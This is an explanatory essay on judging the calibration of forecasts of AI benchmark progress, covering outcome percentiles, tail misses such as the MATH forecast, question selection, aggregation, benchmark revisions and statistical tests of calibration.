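# Forecast track records on AI milestones: judging calibration when outcomes land above the 95th percentile

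## What it means for an outcome to exceed a forecast's 95th percentile

The track records of people who forecast AI progress consist of dated predictions that can be compared with what happened. In 2021, a group of paid forecasters predicted that by 30 June 2022 the best AI system would score 12.7% on MATH, a test made up of competition mathematics problems. The best score on that date was 50.3%, achieved by Google's language model Minerva (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*).

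The forecasters spread their probabilities over all the possible scores rather than predicting only 12.7%. Steinhardt (2023), who had commissioned the forecasts, reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the true score was above the forecast's 95th percentile. The gap between the two numbers isn't enough to judge the forecasters; one also has to know what a 95th percentile is and how often a good forecaster should expect an outcome above it.

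### Reading a forecast distribution

A forecast distribution gives a forecaster's probabilities for every possible value of an outcome, where an ordinary prediction gives only a best guess. Suppose someone asks a forecaster in January what the best AI score will be by December on a new test marked out of 100. (The forecaster and the test are both invented.) She answers:

| Best score by December | Her probability | Running total |
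|---|---|---|
| below 20 | 5% | 5% |
| 20 to 30 | 45% | 50% |
| 30 to 40 | 30% | 80% |
| 40 to 55 | 15% | 95% |
| above 55 | 5% | 100% |

The running total in the right-hand column reaches 5% at a score of 20, so 20 is her 5th percentile. It reaches 50% at a score of 30, her median, which means she thinks the result is as likely to be above 30 as below it. Her 95th percentile is 55. Her 90% interval therefore runs from 20 to 55, extending 25 points above the median but only 10 below. There is nothing wrong with that asymmetry, since she may think a breakthrough is more likely than a standstill.

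In December, the best score turns out to be 40. The running total at 40 is 80%, so the outcome percentile is 80. Statisticians call this the probability integral transform, or PIT, and write it *p = F(x)*, where *x* is the value that occurred and *F(x)* is the running total at *x*. If the score had been 62, the outcome percentile would have been above 95 (her table is too coarse to give an exact figure), which is an upper tail miss. A score of 15 would have been a lower tail miss.

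Test scores, probabilities and percentiles are easy to confuse because all three run from 0 to 100. A score of 40 can easily fall at the 80th percentile of a forecast. In July 2022, Steinhardt gave distributions for the best scores on two tests, MATH and MMLU, as of June 2023. The MATH result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was 86.4%, at the 66th. His median was a little high for MATH and a little low for MMLU, but neither result should have surprised him.

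When an outcome can take only separate values, such as a count, it may not fall at a single percentile of the forecast. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance that an event will happen zero times next year, and it happens zero times, the cumulative probability jumps from 0 to 60% at that outcome, and no single percentile in that range is the right one. The usual remedy is to draw a percentile at random from the range, a method that *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) sets out in general form. The problem hardly arises for scores on a test with thousands of questions, because the steps are so small.

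### One outcome in twenty

Calibration means that, over many questions, events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. Resin and colleagues describe the ideal as outcomes that are indistinguishable from random draws from the forecast distributions. If a forecaster meets that ideal, her outcome percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 100, with a tenth below 10, a tenth between 10 and 20, and so on.

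A calibrated forecaster should see 1 outcome in 20 above her 95th percentile and another 1 in 20 below her 5th. Her forecasts imply that these tail misses will happen occasionally, so a single one doesn't prove she made an error. According to a slide from a statistics course at CUSO, a grouping of universities in western Switzerland, one forecast and one outcome are not enough to assess calibration.

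I would add that "above the 95th percentile" covers a lot of ground.

An outcome at the 96th percentile is mildly surprising, but one that the forecaster gave a one-in-ten-thousand chance counts heavily against that forecast, even though a single case cannot show how well she forecasts in general.

A record with no misses can also be a bad sign. A calibrated forecaster has only about a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of getting through 100 unrelated questions without an upper-tail miss, so if she does, it's more likely that her 95th percentiles are too high. Someone who answers every question with "between 0 and 100" never misses, but the answers are useless for planning. Over 20 questions, though, the chance of no upper-tail miss is still about 36%, so a short record without misses is weak evidence either way.

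### Calibration, sharpness, bias and overconfidence

Forecasts can go wrong in different ways, and we can distinguish most of them by the percentiles at which outcomes land. The examples below show five invented forecasters with ten questions each. Their patterns are clearer than ten real outcomes would usually produce.

| Forecaster | Outcome percentiles, lowest first | Typical width of 90% interval |
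|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 6, 13, 26, 35, 47, 54, 65, 78, 86, 96 | 50 points |
| Calibrated and sharper | 6, 13, 26, 35, 47, 54, 65, 78, 86, 96 | 15 points |
| Biased (too low) | 38, 55, 67, 74, 81, 88, 93, 96, 98, 99 | 20 points |
| Overconfident | 1, 2, 4, 11, 30, 72, 91, 97, 98, 99 | 8 points |
| Needlessly wide | 33, 38, 42, 46, 49, 52, 55, 59, 62, 68 | 80 points |

A forecaster is biased if her distributions sit too low or too high, so that outcomes miss mostly on one side, and overconfident if they are too narrow, so that outcomes miss too often on both sides. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) explains how these faults appear on a histogram of the percentiles at which outcomes land. Bias gives a triangle, forecasts that are too narrow usually give a U, and forecasts that are too wide give a hump in the middle. A forecaster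 should shift her distributions to correct bias and widen them to correct overconfidence. A single upper tail miss, such as the one on MATH, could come from either fault, and a forecaster can have both. Steinhardt thinks that most novices make their intervals too narrow, and he attributes part of his own better results to practice.

Sharpness is how narrow the distributions are, regardless of the outcomes. Percentiles don't measure it, which is why the first two rows of the table have identical percentiles despite differing in sharpness. Sharpness alone doesn't make a forecaster good, since the sharpest forecaster in the table is overconfident. Gneiting and colleagues want forecasters to be as sharp as they can while staying calibrated.

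A simulation shows that two forecasters can both be calibrated even when one is more informative. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer draws a hidden number and then scatters an outcome around it. An ideal forecaster sees the hidden number and centres her distribution on it. A "climatological" forecaster doesn't see it and gives the same broad distribution every time, like someone who forecasts each day's weather from long-run averages. Both are calibrated, with the ideal forecaster's 90% intervals catching 90.0% of the outcomes and the climatological forecaster's catching 90.7%. But the ideal forecaster's intervals were 3.29 units wide on average, against 4.65 for the other's, which makes her forecasts more useful for decisions.

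The same simulation includes a harder case, which the paper takes from Hamill. A chief forecaster assigns each question at random to one of three students. One always aims too high, another too low, and the third aims correctly but spreads the probability too widely. Although every forecast is wrong, the pooled outcome percentiles are almost perfectly even, and the 90% intervals catch 89.5% of the outcomes. Even percentiles are therefore necessary for good forecasting but not sufficient. Resin and colleagues define a stricter standard, auto-calibration, which requires outcomes to match the forecast for every distinct distribution the forecaster issues. They concede that this is hard to check outside simple yes-or-no questions. In AI, a forecaster who aims too low on mathematics tests and too high on robotics could look fine on average across the two.

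### Whose percentile it is

In cases like MATH, the outcome was higher than the forecast's 95th percentile, which was set before anyone knew the result. People sometimes describe these cases as "predictions that exceeded the 95th percentile of outcomes", but this reverses the two, since the prediction was the lower number. A 95th percentile of outcomes would also require many outcomes to rank, and a question about the best score on one date has only one.

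Even careful writers sometimes say that a forecast exceeds its 95th percentile when they mean that the outcome does. Steinhardt, for example, writes of the probability that "each of these forecasts exceed their 95th percentile". He calculated the probability that the 2024 score on MATH would exceed the 95th percentile of other people's forecasts. Using a 2023 forecast from the public website Metaculus, he put that probability at about 25% for the superforecasters in a 2022 tournament. Their own distribution assigned this a 5% probability, by definition.

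If a hundred panelists each give a single number, the 95th percentile of those numbers measures how much the panelists disagree, which can be mistaken for how unsure each of them was. They could all give 12% and all be very unsure of it.

### What MATH and MMLU test

The MATH dataset, from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues' *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), has 12,500 problems from American high school competitions, 5,000 of them set aside for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and five levels of difficulty. The system must produce the final answer rather than choose from a list, so blind guessing scores close to zero. A program checks each answer against the correct one.

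The language models of 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. For a rough human comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the problems to each of a handful of university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. The researchers also extended the trend in scores as models grew, and found that a model would need about 10<sup>35</sup> parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40%. Minerva passed 40% about fifteen months later with 540 billion parameters, or about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup>. However, the researchers had offered the calculation as a reason to expect that progress would need new methods, not as a forecast that 40% was out of reach.

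MMLU tests knowledge over a much wider range. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes its 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and US history, at levels from elementary school to professional exams. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25%. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%, and people recruited online with no special training scored 34.5%. The researchers estimated expert level at 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of human exam candidates where available and educated guesses elsewhere. That percentile describes the distribution of human scores and is unrelated to the 95th percentile of a forecast.

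Both scales stop at 100%, which limits how far an outcome can exceed a forecast's 95th percentile. Steinhardt's 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 97.5%, so the outcome could exceed it by at most 2.5 points. In 2021, most of the scale lay above the forecasts.

### Who makes the forecasts

A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics and economics, but the term is also used more loosely. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* marks "Superforecasting" as a registered trademark, while Steinhardt uses "superforecasters" in his final ranking for the paid forecasters he had hired elsewhere. It is therefore useful to check who chose each group of superforecasters, and on what record, before comparing them.

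Domain experts are forecasters chosen for their knowledge of the subject, here AI. The 2022 tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts to forecast subjects from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. A bioweapons expert who took part was therefore an expert on only some of the questions, which did not include those on the MATH benchmark. Experts also talk about the future far more often than they write down probabilities. After the 2022 results, Steinhardt believed, based on hallway conversations, that experts had underestimated progress even more than the forecasters had. A year later, the experts who had registered formal forecasts did rather well, and he suspects that some of the difference comes from which experts choose to register.

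"Metaculus forecast 60%" can refer to more than one number. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the site's Community Prediction, which is open to anyone and combines the forecasts of everybody on the site, and its group of professional forecasters. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, scored another product, the site's proprietary aggregate, called "the Metaculus prediction".

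Hypermind, the platform behind the 12.7%, recruits forecasters who compete for prize money. They are usually paid according to a proper scoring rule, a formula that maximizes their expected score when they report what they believe. The published figure was an aggregate forecast, a single distribution combining those of many participants, so the miss on MATH reflects the group and the method of combining forecasts as much as any one person. The groups also overlap, since one commenter on Steinhardt's results had forecast both for Hypermind and in the 2022 tournament. He had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score months before the public did.

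## Choosing and preparing the forecasts to judge

People remember the 12.7% forecast for MATH because it was so far off. To find out whether AI forecasters are calibrated, an analyst has to judge it alongside forgotten forecasts and prepare them all in the same way. The analyst has to decide, in this order, which questions to include, when to read each forecast, which direction counts as faster progress, how to combine the forecasters' predictions, and which result counts as the outcome. Any of these decisions can turn a tail miss into an ordinary result, or the reverse, so the analyst should write down the rules before looking at the outcomes.

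### Fixing the question set

Suppose a calibrated forecaster answers 200 unrelated questions. About 10 outcomes should land above her 95th percentiles. If a critic presents only those 10 as her record, her 90% intervals will have caught none of the outcomes shown. Selecting outcomes this way would give any forecaster zero coverage. A much worse forecaster with 10 upper-tail misses in only 20 questions would leave the critic with the same kind of list, because the list omits how many questions each forecaster answered.

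A collection of famous misses can show that tail misses happen and how large they get, but not how often they happen. To estimate their frequency, the analyst needs to choose questions by a rule that doesn't depend on the outcomes, such as "every numerical question about AI that this platform closed between these two dates", and report every question the rule selects, including the dull ones.

Selection on outcomes isn't always obvious. Some benchmarks became famous because scores on them rose quickly, so choosing well-known benchmarks in hindsight selects for fast progress. Tournament organisers can still choose a benchmark because of past surprises, since nobody knows the next result yet.

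Evaluators also need a rule for unresolved questions. Some are harmless to drop, such as one about how OpenAI would rate its models' persuasiveness, which became meaningless when OpenAI removed that category from its risk framework. Questions about when something will happen are harder, because the ones that have resolved so far are disproportionately those where the event happened early.

### The forecaster's dilemma

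Choosing forecasts based on their outcomes also distorts comparisons between forecasters. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, point out that if people only evaluate forecasts after a catastrophe, forecasters do best by always predicting one. They mention the economists who became famous for predicting the 2007–08 financial crisis, whom the public then credited with superior foresight in general.

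A small example shows how the distortion works. Outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One forecaster gives exactly that distribution every time. Another gives the same curve centred on 1, so she is always too high. We score them with the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability density a forecaster gave to the value that occurred (higher is better). For an outcome *z*, the high forecaster's advantage is

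*−(z − 1)²/2 + z²/2 = z − 0.5*

Since *z* averages 0, she loses by an average of 0.5 per question over all outcomes. But she wins whenever *z* is above 0.5, which includes every outcome above 1.645, the true 95th percentile.

| | Correct forecaster | Forecaster centred 1 too high |
|---|---|---|
| Average log score, all outcomes | −1.42 | −1.92 |
| Average log score, outcomes above 1.645 only | −3.12 | −1.55 |
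| Share of all outcomes above her 95th percentile | 5% | 0.4% |
| Share of all outcomes below her 5th percentile | 5% | 26% |
| Share of outcomes above 1.645 that exceed her 95th percentile | 100% | 8% |

On the selected outcomes, the high forecaster looks close to calibrated, with 8% landing above her 95th percentile. Her forecasts are too high, since 26% of all outcomes fall below her 5th percentile, but the selection excludes those questions.

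Lerch and colleagues got the same reversal in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes and a biased forecaster whose forecasts were 2.5 too high. They used the log score as a penalty, so lower was better. Over all outcomes, the best possible forecaster averaged 1.22 and the biased one 5.90. On outcomes above 1.64, the biased forecaster scored better, averaging 1.88 against 2.30. The reversal disappeared when outcomes were highly predictable, because the best forecaster then knew in advance which ones would be extreme.

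AI progress isn't very predictable. If someone forecast 50% on MATH in 2021, we can't tell from the MATH result alone whether they understood language models better than other forecasters or just forecast high scores on everything.

Analysts can still give extra weight to fast progress, usually with a threshold-weighted version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the forecaster's cumulative probability with the outcome at every possible value. The analyst picks a threshold, such as 50% on a benchmark, and counts only the comparisons above it, but keeps every question in the set, including those with low outcomes. A forecaster gets no penalty if her whole distribution and the outcome are both below the threshold, as *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) explains for extreme weather, but she is penalized for predicting an extreme that doesn't happen. With the threshold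 at 1.64, the biased forecaster in the simulation ranked last again, with a penalty of 0.575 against 0.018 for the best forecaster.

Weighting can hide differences between forecasters, though. A third forecaster in the simulation, who always gave the long-run distribution, scored 0.019 with weighting, almost level with the best, although the ordinary CRPS separated them clearly (0.57 against 0.46). In several experiments by Lerch and colleagues, tests using weighted scores were no better at identifying the superior forecaster than tests using the ordinary log score. For a short record of AI forecasts, I'd start with the ordinary score on the full question set.

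Analysts can also safely select questions by forecast rather than by outcome. For example, they can take all the questions on which a forecaster gave less than a 10% chance of a score above 50% and count how often such a score occurred. For experts who gave only best guesses, *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) offers a remedy similar to the threshold-weighted score.

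### When to read each forecast

Forecasters on public platforms can usually update their forecasts until the question closes, by which time the answer may be nearly known. Someone who updates a forecast of December's best score on 30 December is mostly reporting that score. An analyst who uses each forecast as it stood at the close will find narrow distributions that look well informed but are weak evidence of how far ahead anyone can predict.

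One sensible rule is to read every forecast the same length of time before its question resolves, such as 12 months. Another is to read it after a fixed fraction of the question's life, such as a quarter, which leaves time for several people to forecast before the answer becomes obvious. The first rule makes the questions more comparable in difficulty, since the second mixes forecasts made weeks ahead with forecasts made years ahead. Under either rule, each question should count once, because reading the same question every month for a year gives 12 percentiles but only one outcome.

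Even a few weeks' difference in when forecasts were made can matter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey by AI Digest in which 421 people forecast results for the end of 2025. One question was about FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. While people were still answering, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast from before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result of 40.7%, and the median from after it was around 10% too high. The overall median of 40% was very close to the result, but it appears to combine forecasts from people who knew about o3 with forecasts from people who didn't.

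The analyst should also record what the organisers told the forecasters. The same survey gave $4.7 billion as the starting point for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch estimated about $6.4 billion for the end of that year, counting only OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the forecasters' error on revenue may therefore come from the organisers' outdated starting figure.

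### Putting every question on one scale

A high value means fast progress on a question about benchmark scores, but slow progress on a question about dates, error rates or the cost of running a model. To look for bias across all of these, the analyst has to reverse some of the percentiles so that a high one always means faster progress than the forecaster expected. If a milestone arrives at the 3rd percentile of a forecaster's distribution of dates, much earlier than expected, the analyst records it as the 97th. For yes-or-no questions, the analyst can reword the event, so that a 10% chance of a benchmark remaining unsolved becomes a 90% chance of somebody solving it.

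Without this step, the diagnosis can be wrong. Suppose a forecaster underestimates progress on everything. Outcomes on her five benchmark questions land between the 90th and 98th percentiles of her forecasts, and outcomes on her five date questions land between the 2nd and 10th. Together they form the U shape of an overconfident forecaster. Reversing the date percentiles puts all ten between the 90th and 98th, which points to bias instead.

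For some questions, a high outcome doesn't necessarily mean faster AI progress. The AI Digest survey, for example, asked what share of Americans would name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem. A high share wouldn't mean that AI had become more capable. Such a question can be used to test coverage, but not to test whether people underestimate AI progress. The analyst should decide which questions to exclude from the second test before seeing the results, because it's easy to find a reason afterwards to exclude an inconvenient one.

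Units don't matter at this stage. An outcome falls at the same percentile whether revenue is measured in dollars or as a logarithm, because taking logarithms keeps the values in the same order.

### Choosing the aggregate

When many people have answered the same question, "the group's 95th percentile" can have several meanings. Suppose two forecasters both give normal distributions with a standard deviation of 5, one centred on 20 and the other on 50, and the outcome is 50.

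| | 90% interval | Percentile of an outcome of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Low forecaster | 11.8 to 28.2 | above 99.9 |
| High forecaster | 41.8 to 58.2 | 50 |
| Average of their percentiles | 26.8 to 43.2 | 99.9 |
| Pooled distribution | 13.6 to 56.4 | 75 |

Averaging the two 95th percentiles gives about 43, and the outcome is above that, so it counts as an upper tail miss. Pooling means averaging the probabilities instead, as if we tossed a coin to decide which forecaster to believe. The pool's 95th percentile is about 56, and the same outcome falls at its 75th percentile, which is unremarkable. Whether the outcome counts as a miss therefore depends on how the two forecasts are combined.

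Statisticians call the pooled version the linear pool. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) notes that averaging percentiles instead gives a sharper result and keeps the shape the forecasts have in common. Here, averaging percentiles gives a single bell curve centred on 35, a value that both forecasters considered very unlikely, while the linear pool preserves their disagreement as two humps. The linear pool also gives the same answer on any scale, but averaging percentiles doesn't. For example, the average of $10 billion and $1,000 billion is $505 billion on an ordinary scale but $100 billion on a logarithmic one.

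Neither pooling forecasts nor averaging their percentiles guarantees calibration. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, show that pooling tends to spread forecasts out, so a pool of calibrated forecasters who disagree is too wide. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) finds that the excess width grows with the disagreement, and that averaging percentiles does better on calibration but still fails the stricter standard of auto-calibration. The extra width can help if the individual forecasters are overconfident. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, cites work by Hora showing that a pool of such forecasters may be better calibrated than its members. Because the pool tends to be too wide, an outcome above its 95th percentile is usually stronger evidence against a group than one above the average of the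 members' 95th percentiles.

Reports on expert panels often describe "the median expert", which can hide a large minority. If 60 of 100 panelists hold the low forecast above and 40 hold the high one, the median of their 95th percentiles is 28. An outcome of 50 is far above 28, even though it was the central estimate of 40 panelists. In the pooled distribution, 50 is at the 80th percentile.

A median best guess can be misleading too. On Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, the median forecast in the AI Digest survey was 62% and the result was 82%. That looks like a bad miss, but Epoch AI found that 70% of the 130 valid 80% intervals that individuals gave for this question contained the result. (That is still only one test of the group, since all 130 people faced the same outcome.)

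The fairest choice is usually the aggregate that the organisers published before the outcome, because readers at the time relied on it. If the individual forecasts are available, the analyst should also calculate the other version of the aggregate and report whether the outcome still lands above the 95th percentile.

### Checking the resolution

The outcome also needs checking, because benchmarks can change after people have forecast them. OSWorld has 361 tasks that test whether an AI system can use a computer. Epoch AI's review found that an update in July 2025 had altered most of the tasks, and that the developers had since changed about 10% of the instructions. Another 10% or so of the tasks depend on live websites, so they can become harder or impossible without anyone editing them. Where the developers fixed impossible tasks, scores would rise even if the AI systems hadn't improved.

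The benchmark's name doesn't always show which version someone used. XLANG, the research group behind the benchmark, calls the July version OSWorld-Verified on its *OSWorld* page and asks users to compare their results with the new scores. But Epoch found that people still mostly write "OSWorld", and *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* says that XLANG kept the data in the same place as before.

In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for OSWorld was 60%. Epoch AI first reported the result as 66.3% and later revised it to 72.6%, which doubled the median's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. For a forecaster whose 95th percentile was 70%, the revision would have moved the result from below that percentile to above it.

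Many of FrontierMath's questions contained mistakes. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page said an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* put the final figure at 42%. Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. All models scored higher on the new version, and their ranking stayed much the same, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an agency's blog post.

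The near-perfect median forecast of 40% for the end of 2025 was therefore a forecast of scores on a flawed test. Rescoring it against the corrected version would be unfair, since nobody could have had that version in mind at the time. But treating it as an accurate forecast of how much of the mathematics AI systems could do would also be a mistake. In addition, the starting score of about 25% came from OpenAI's own evaluation of o3, while Epoch measured the final result. The highest score Epoch recorded for o3 was closer to 18.7%.

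LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, is designed to have changing problem sets, and Inspect Evals' *LiveCodeBench-Pro* documentation shows that users can select them by quarter. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked for forecasts of the best score on the hard problems, and the median expert forecast for 2026 was 14%. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the set for the third quarter of 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* accepts that scores on later sets may be lower, but says that the question will resolve at 33% or more.

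According to a reader's comment on that post, the hard set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's score of 33% means it solved five. With so few problems, a system that solves 14% of such problems in the long run would get five or more right about 5% of the time by luck. If ten such systems each tried independently, the chance that at least one would do so is about 40%. GPT-5.2 probably was a real improvement, since the four leading models before it had solved only one problem each. Still, a rule that keeps the best score from any system will tend to select lucky scores, which pushes outcomes towards the upper tail.

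Missing evaluations can instead make the resolved score too low. The AI Digest question on RE-Bench, which tests machine learning research tasks, resolved at 1.13 using Gemini 3 Pro's results on five of the seven tasks. Epoch thinks it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have scored higher if someone had tested them. In such cases, the analyst should note the version of the test, who ran it and which systems they included. If two resolutions are defensible, she should calculate the outcome's percentile under both.

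### When the answer isn't a probability

Sometimes a forecast needs checking against the question forecasters were asked. One LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. Panelists had to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each scenario as the best match. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, and the institute's report first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

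Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the problem, and the blogger titotal worked through the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She also thinks the panel would pick "rapid" with 90% probability if progress was rapid, and with 20% probability if it wasn't. Her probability that the panel picks "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

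If she is forecasting a vote share instead, and expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" in a rapid world and 20% otherwise, her average expected share is also 36%, but her median is 20%, because she thinks the rapid world is less likely than not. Which she should report depends on how the organisers score her. LEAP used squared error, which favours the average, but probably few panelists worked this out during a long survey. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

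The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording to vote shares in the report and in *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which announced the results. Its researchers defended the design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count votes. They also said the error had no large effect on the report's main findings, which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal found both points reasonable but replied that a prediction of votes mixes an expert's beliefs about AI with her beliefs about the panel. He would ask for the probability directly and add separate questions that the institute can score.

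The new wording doesn't address Bouchard's other objection. Even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and Bouchard suspected that such an ambitious baseline had influenced the answers.

A more basic limitation is that the vote shares don't include the uncertainty needed to test calibration. An expert who answered 23% gave a single estimate of a future vote share, without saying how far off it might be. If 60% of the panel chooses "rapid" in 2030, her error will be 37 points, but we won't be able to calculate the outcome's percentile because she gave no forecast distribution.

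## Testing calibration with percentiles

Once the analyst has settled the questions and the rules, she has one percentile per question, marking where the outcome fell in the forecast distribution. If the forecaster was calibrated, these percentiles should look like random draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 100. Several tests can check this, but they are sensitive to different faults, so a forecaster can pass one and fail another on the same record.

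### Why the percentiles should be evenly spread

For an outcome *y* and a forecast distribution *F*, the outcome percentile is *u = F(y)*, written as a fraction between 0 and 1. It is at or below 0.2 exactly when the outcome is at or below the forecaster's 20th percentile, and she gave that a 20% chance. If her probabilities are right, the same holds for any other fraction *p*:

*P(u ≤ p) = P(y ≤ F⁻¹(p)) = p*

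Here *F⁻¹(p)* is the value she gave the outcome a probability *p* of not exceeding. A quantity that behaves this way for every *p* has a uniform distribution. The argument holds for any shape of *F*, so a benchmark score and a revenue figure can go in the same list.

When the spread is uneven, it mainly forms the triangle, U or hump that Gneiting and colleagues describe. The next table gives the long-run share of outcomes in each fifth of the forecast distribution, assuming outcomes and forecasts both follow bell curves and the forecaster makes one large mistake.

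| Forecaster | Lowest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest fifth | Below 5th percentile | Above 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Biased: centred one standard deviation too low | 3% | 7% | 12% | 21% | 56% | 0.4% | 26% |
| Overconfident: half the correct width | 34% | 11% | 10% | 11% | 34% | 21% | 21% |
| Underconfident: twice the correct width | 5% | 26% | 39% | 26% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

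The biased and overconfident forecasters have upper-tail misses at similar rates, 26% and 21%, so the analyst has to look at the lower tail to tell them apart.

These shapes are hard to see in a short record. If a calibrated forecaster answers 20 unrelated questions and the analyst sorts the percentiles into ten equal bins, there is a 79% chance that at least one bin will be empty. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, advises choosing the number of bins with care when there are few outcomes. For small samples, Gneiting and colleagues consider it adequate to plot the share of outcomes at or below each percentile against a diagonal line, which needs no bins.

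Published forecasts often give only a few percentiles, such as the 5th, 50th and 95th, so the analyst knows which range an outcome fell into but not its exact percentile. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) says this is enough for a histogram, and suggests splitting an outcome between two neighbouring bins if it lands exactly on the boundary.

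### Counting hits and misses

The simplest test counts how many outcomes fell inside intervals of a stated probability *λ*. For a calibrated forecaster with *n* independent questions, the number of hits *c* follows a binomial distribution:

*P(c = k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] λᵏ (1 − λ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ*

An exact test adds up the probabilities of every count at least as low as the one observed. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% intervals on 20 questions, and 12 outcomes fall inside them when 16 were expected. A calibrated forecaster would get 12 or fewer 3.2% of the time. The probability of 13 or fewer is 8.7%, which most analysts would not count as a failure.

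The same arithmetic works for upper tail misses, which should happen with probability 0.05. With four independent questions, the chance of two or more is

*1 − 0.95⁴ − 4 × 0.05 × 0.95³ = 0.014*

or about 1.4%. This assumes that the analyst had decided beforehand to count only upper tail misses. If two lower tail misses would have struck her just as much, the relevant chance is 2.8%. If any two outcomes outside the 90% intervals would have done, it is 5.2%.

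Counting the outcomes that fall outside an interval treats mild and extreme misses alike and ignores where outcomes fall inside it. The result also depends on which interval the analyst picks. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, calculates that testing ten levels separately, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would give about a 40% risk of at least one false alarm if the tests were independent. The true figure is somewhat lower because the tests share the same outcomes. The usual Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which makes real miscalibration harder to detect.

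### Comparing the whole list with an even spread

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses all the percentiles at once. For each *p*, the analyst takes the share of percentiles at or below *p* and compares it with *p* itself. The test statistic is the largest gap:

*D = max |share of percentiles at or below p − p|*

An evaluator rejects calibration at the 5% level if *D*, the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the outcomes' percentiles and a uniform one, exceeds roughly *√(ln 40 / (2n))*, where *n* is the number of questions. This threshold is 0.43 for 10 questions, 0.30 for 20 and 0.14 for 100.

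This test is good at finding bias, because a one-sided shift opens a wide gap in the middle of the range, but it is much weaker in the tails. Suppose four of 20 outcomes land above the 95th percentile and the other 16 are spread evenly below it. A calibrated forecaster would have only a 1.6% chance of four or more such misses, yet the gap at 0.95 is 0.15, half of what the test requires. It would take eight such misses to make the gap large enough.

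There are two common remedies. The Anderson-Darling test gives more weight to departures near 0 and 1, which makes it more sensitive to faults in the tails, as *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* notes. With the percentiles in ascending order, its statistic is

*A² = −n − (1/n) Σ (2i − 1) [ln uᵢ + ln(1 − uₙ₊₁₋ᵢ)]*

and the analyst rejects calibration at the 5% level if it exceeds about 2.49.

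The other remedy is to fold the percentiles around the median by calculating *v = |2u − 1|*. This value is 0 for an outcome at the median and close to 1 for an outcome at either extreme. An outcome lies inside the central 90% interval exactly when *v* is at most 0.9, so a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the folded values checks the coverage of every central interval at once. For safety work, Valentin recommends a one-sided version that rejects forecasts for being too narrow but never for being too wide.

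Folding removes the distinction between outcomes that were too high and those that were too low. Valentin says the one-sided folded test effectively cannot detect bias, and this is fair for small biases. If a forecaster is a quarter of a standard deviation too low, her 90% intervals still contain 89% of outcomes. If she is one standard deviation too low, they contain only 74%. A long enough record would then fail the test, but the analyst would have to go back to the unfolded percentiles to see why.

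### Fisher's method

Fisher's method, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, takes account of how extreme each miss is. For each question, the analyst takes the probability the forecaster gave to an outcome at least as high as the one that occurred, which is *1 − u*, and calculates

*X = −2 Σ ln(1 − uᵢ)*

If the forecaster is calibrated and the questions are independent, *X* follows a chi-squared distribution with *2n* degrees of freedom.

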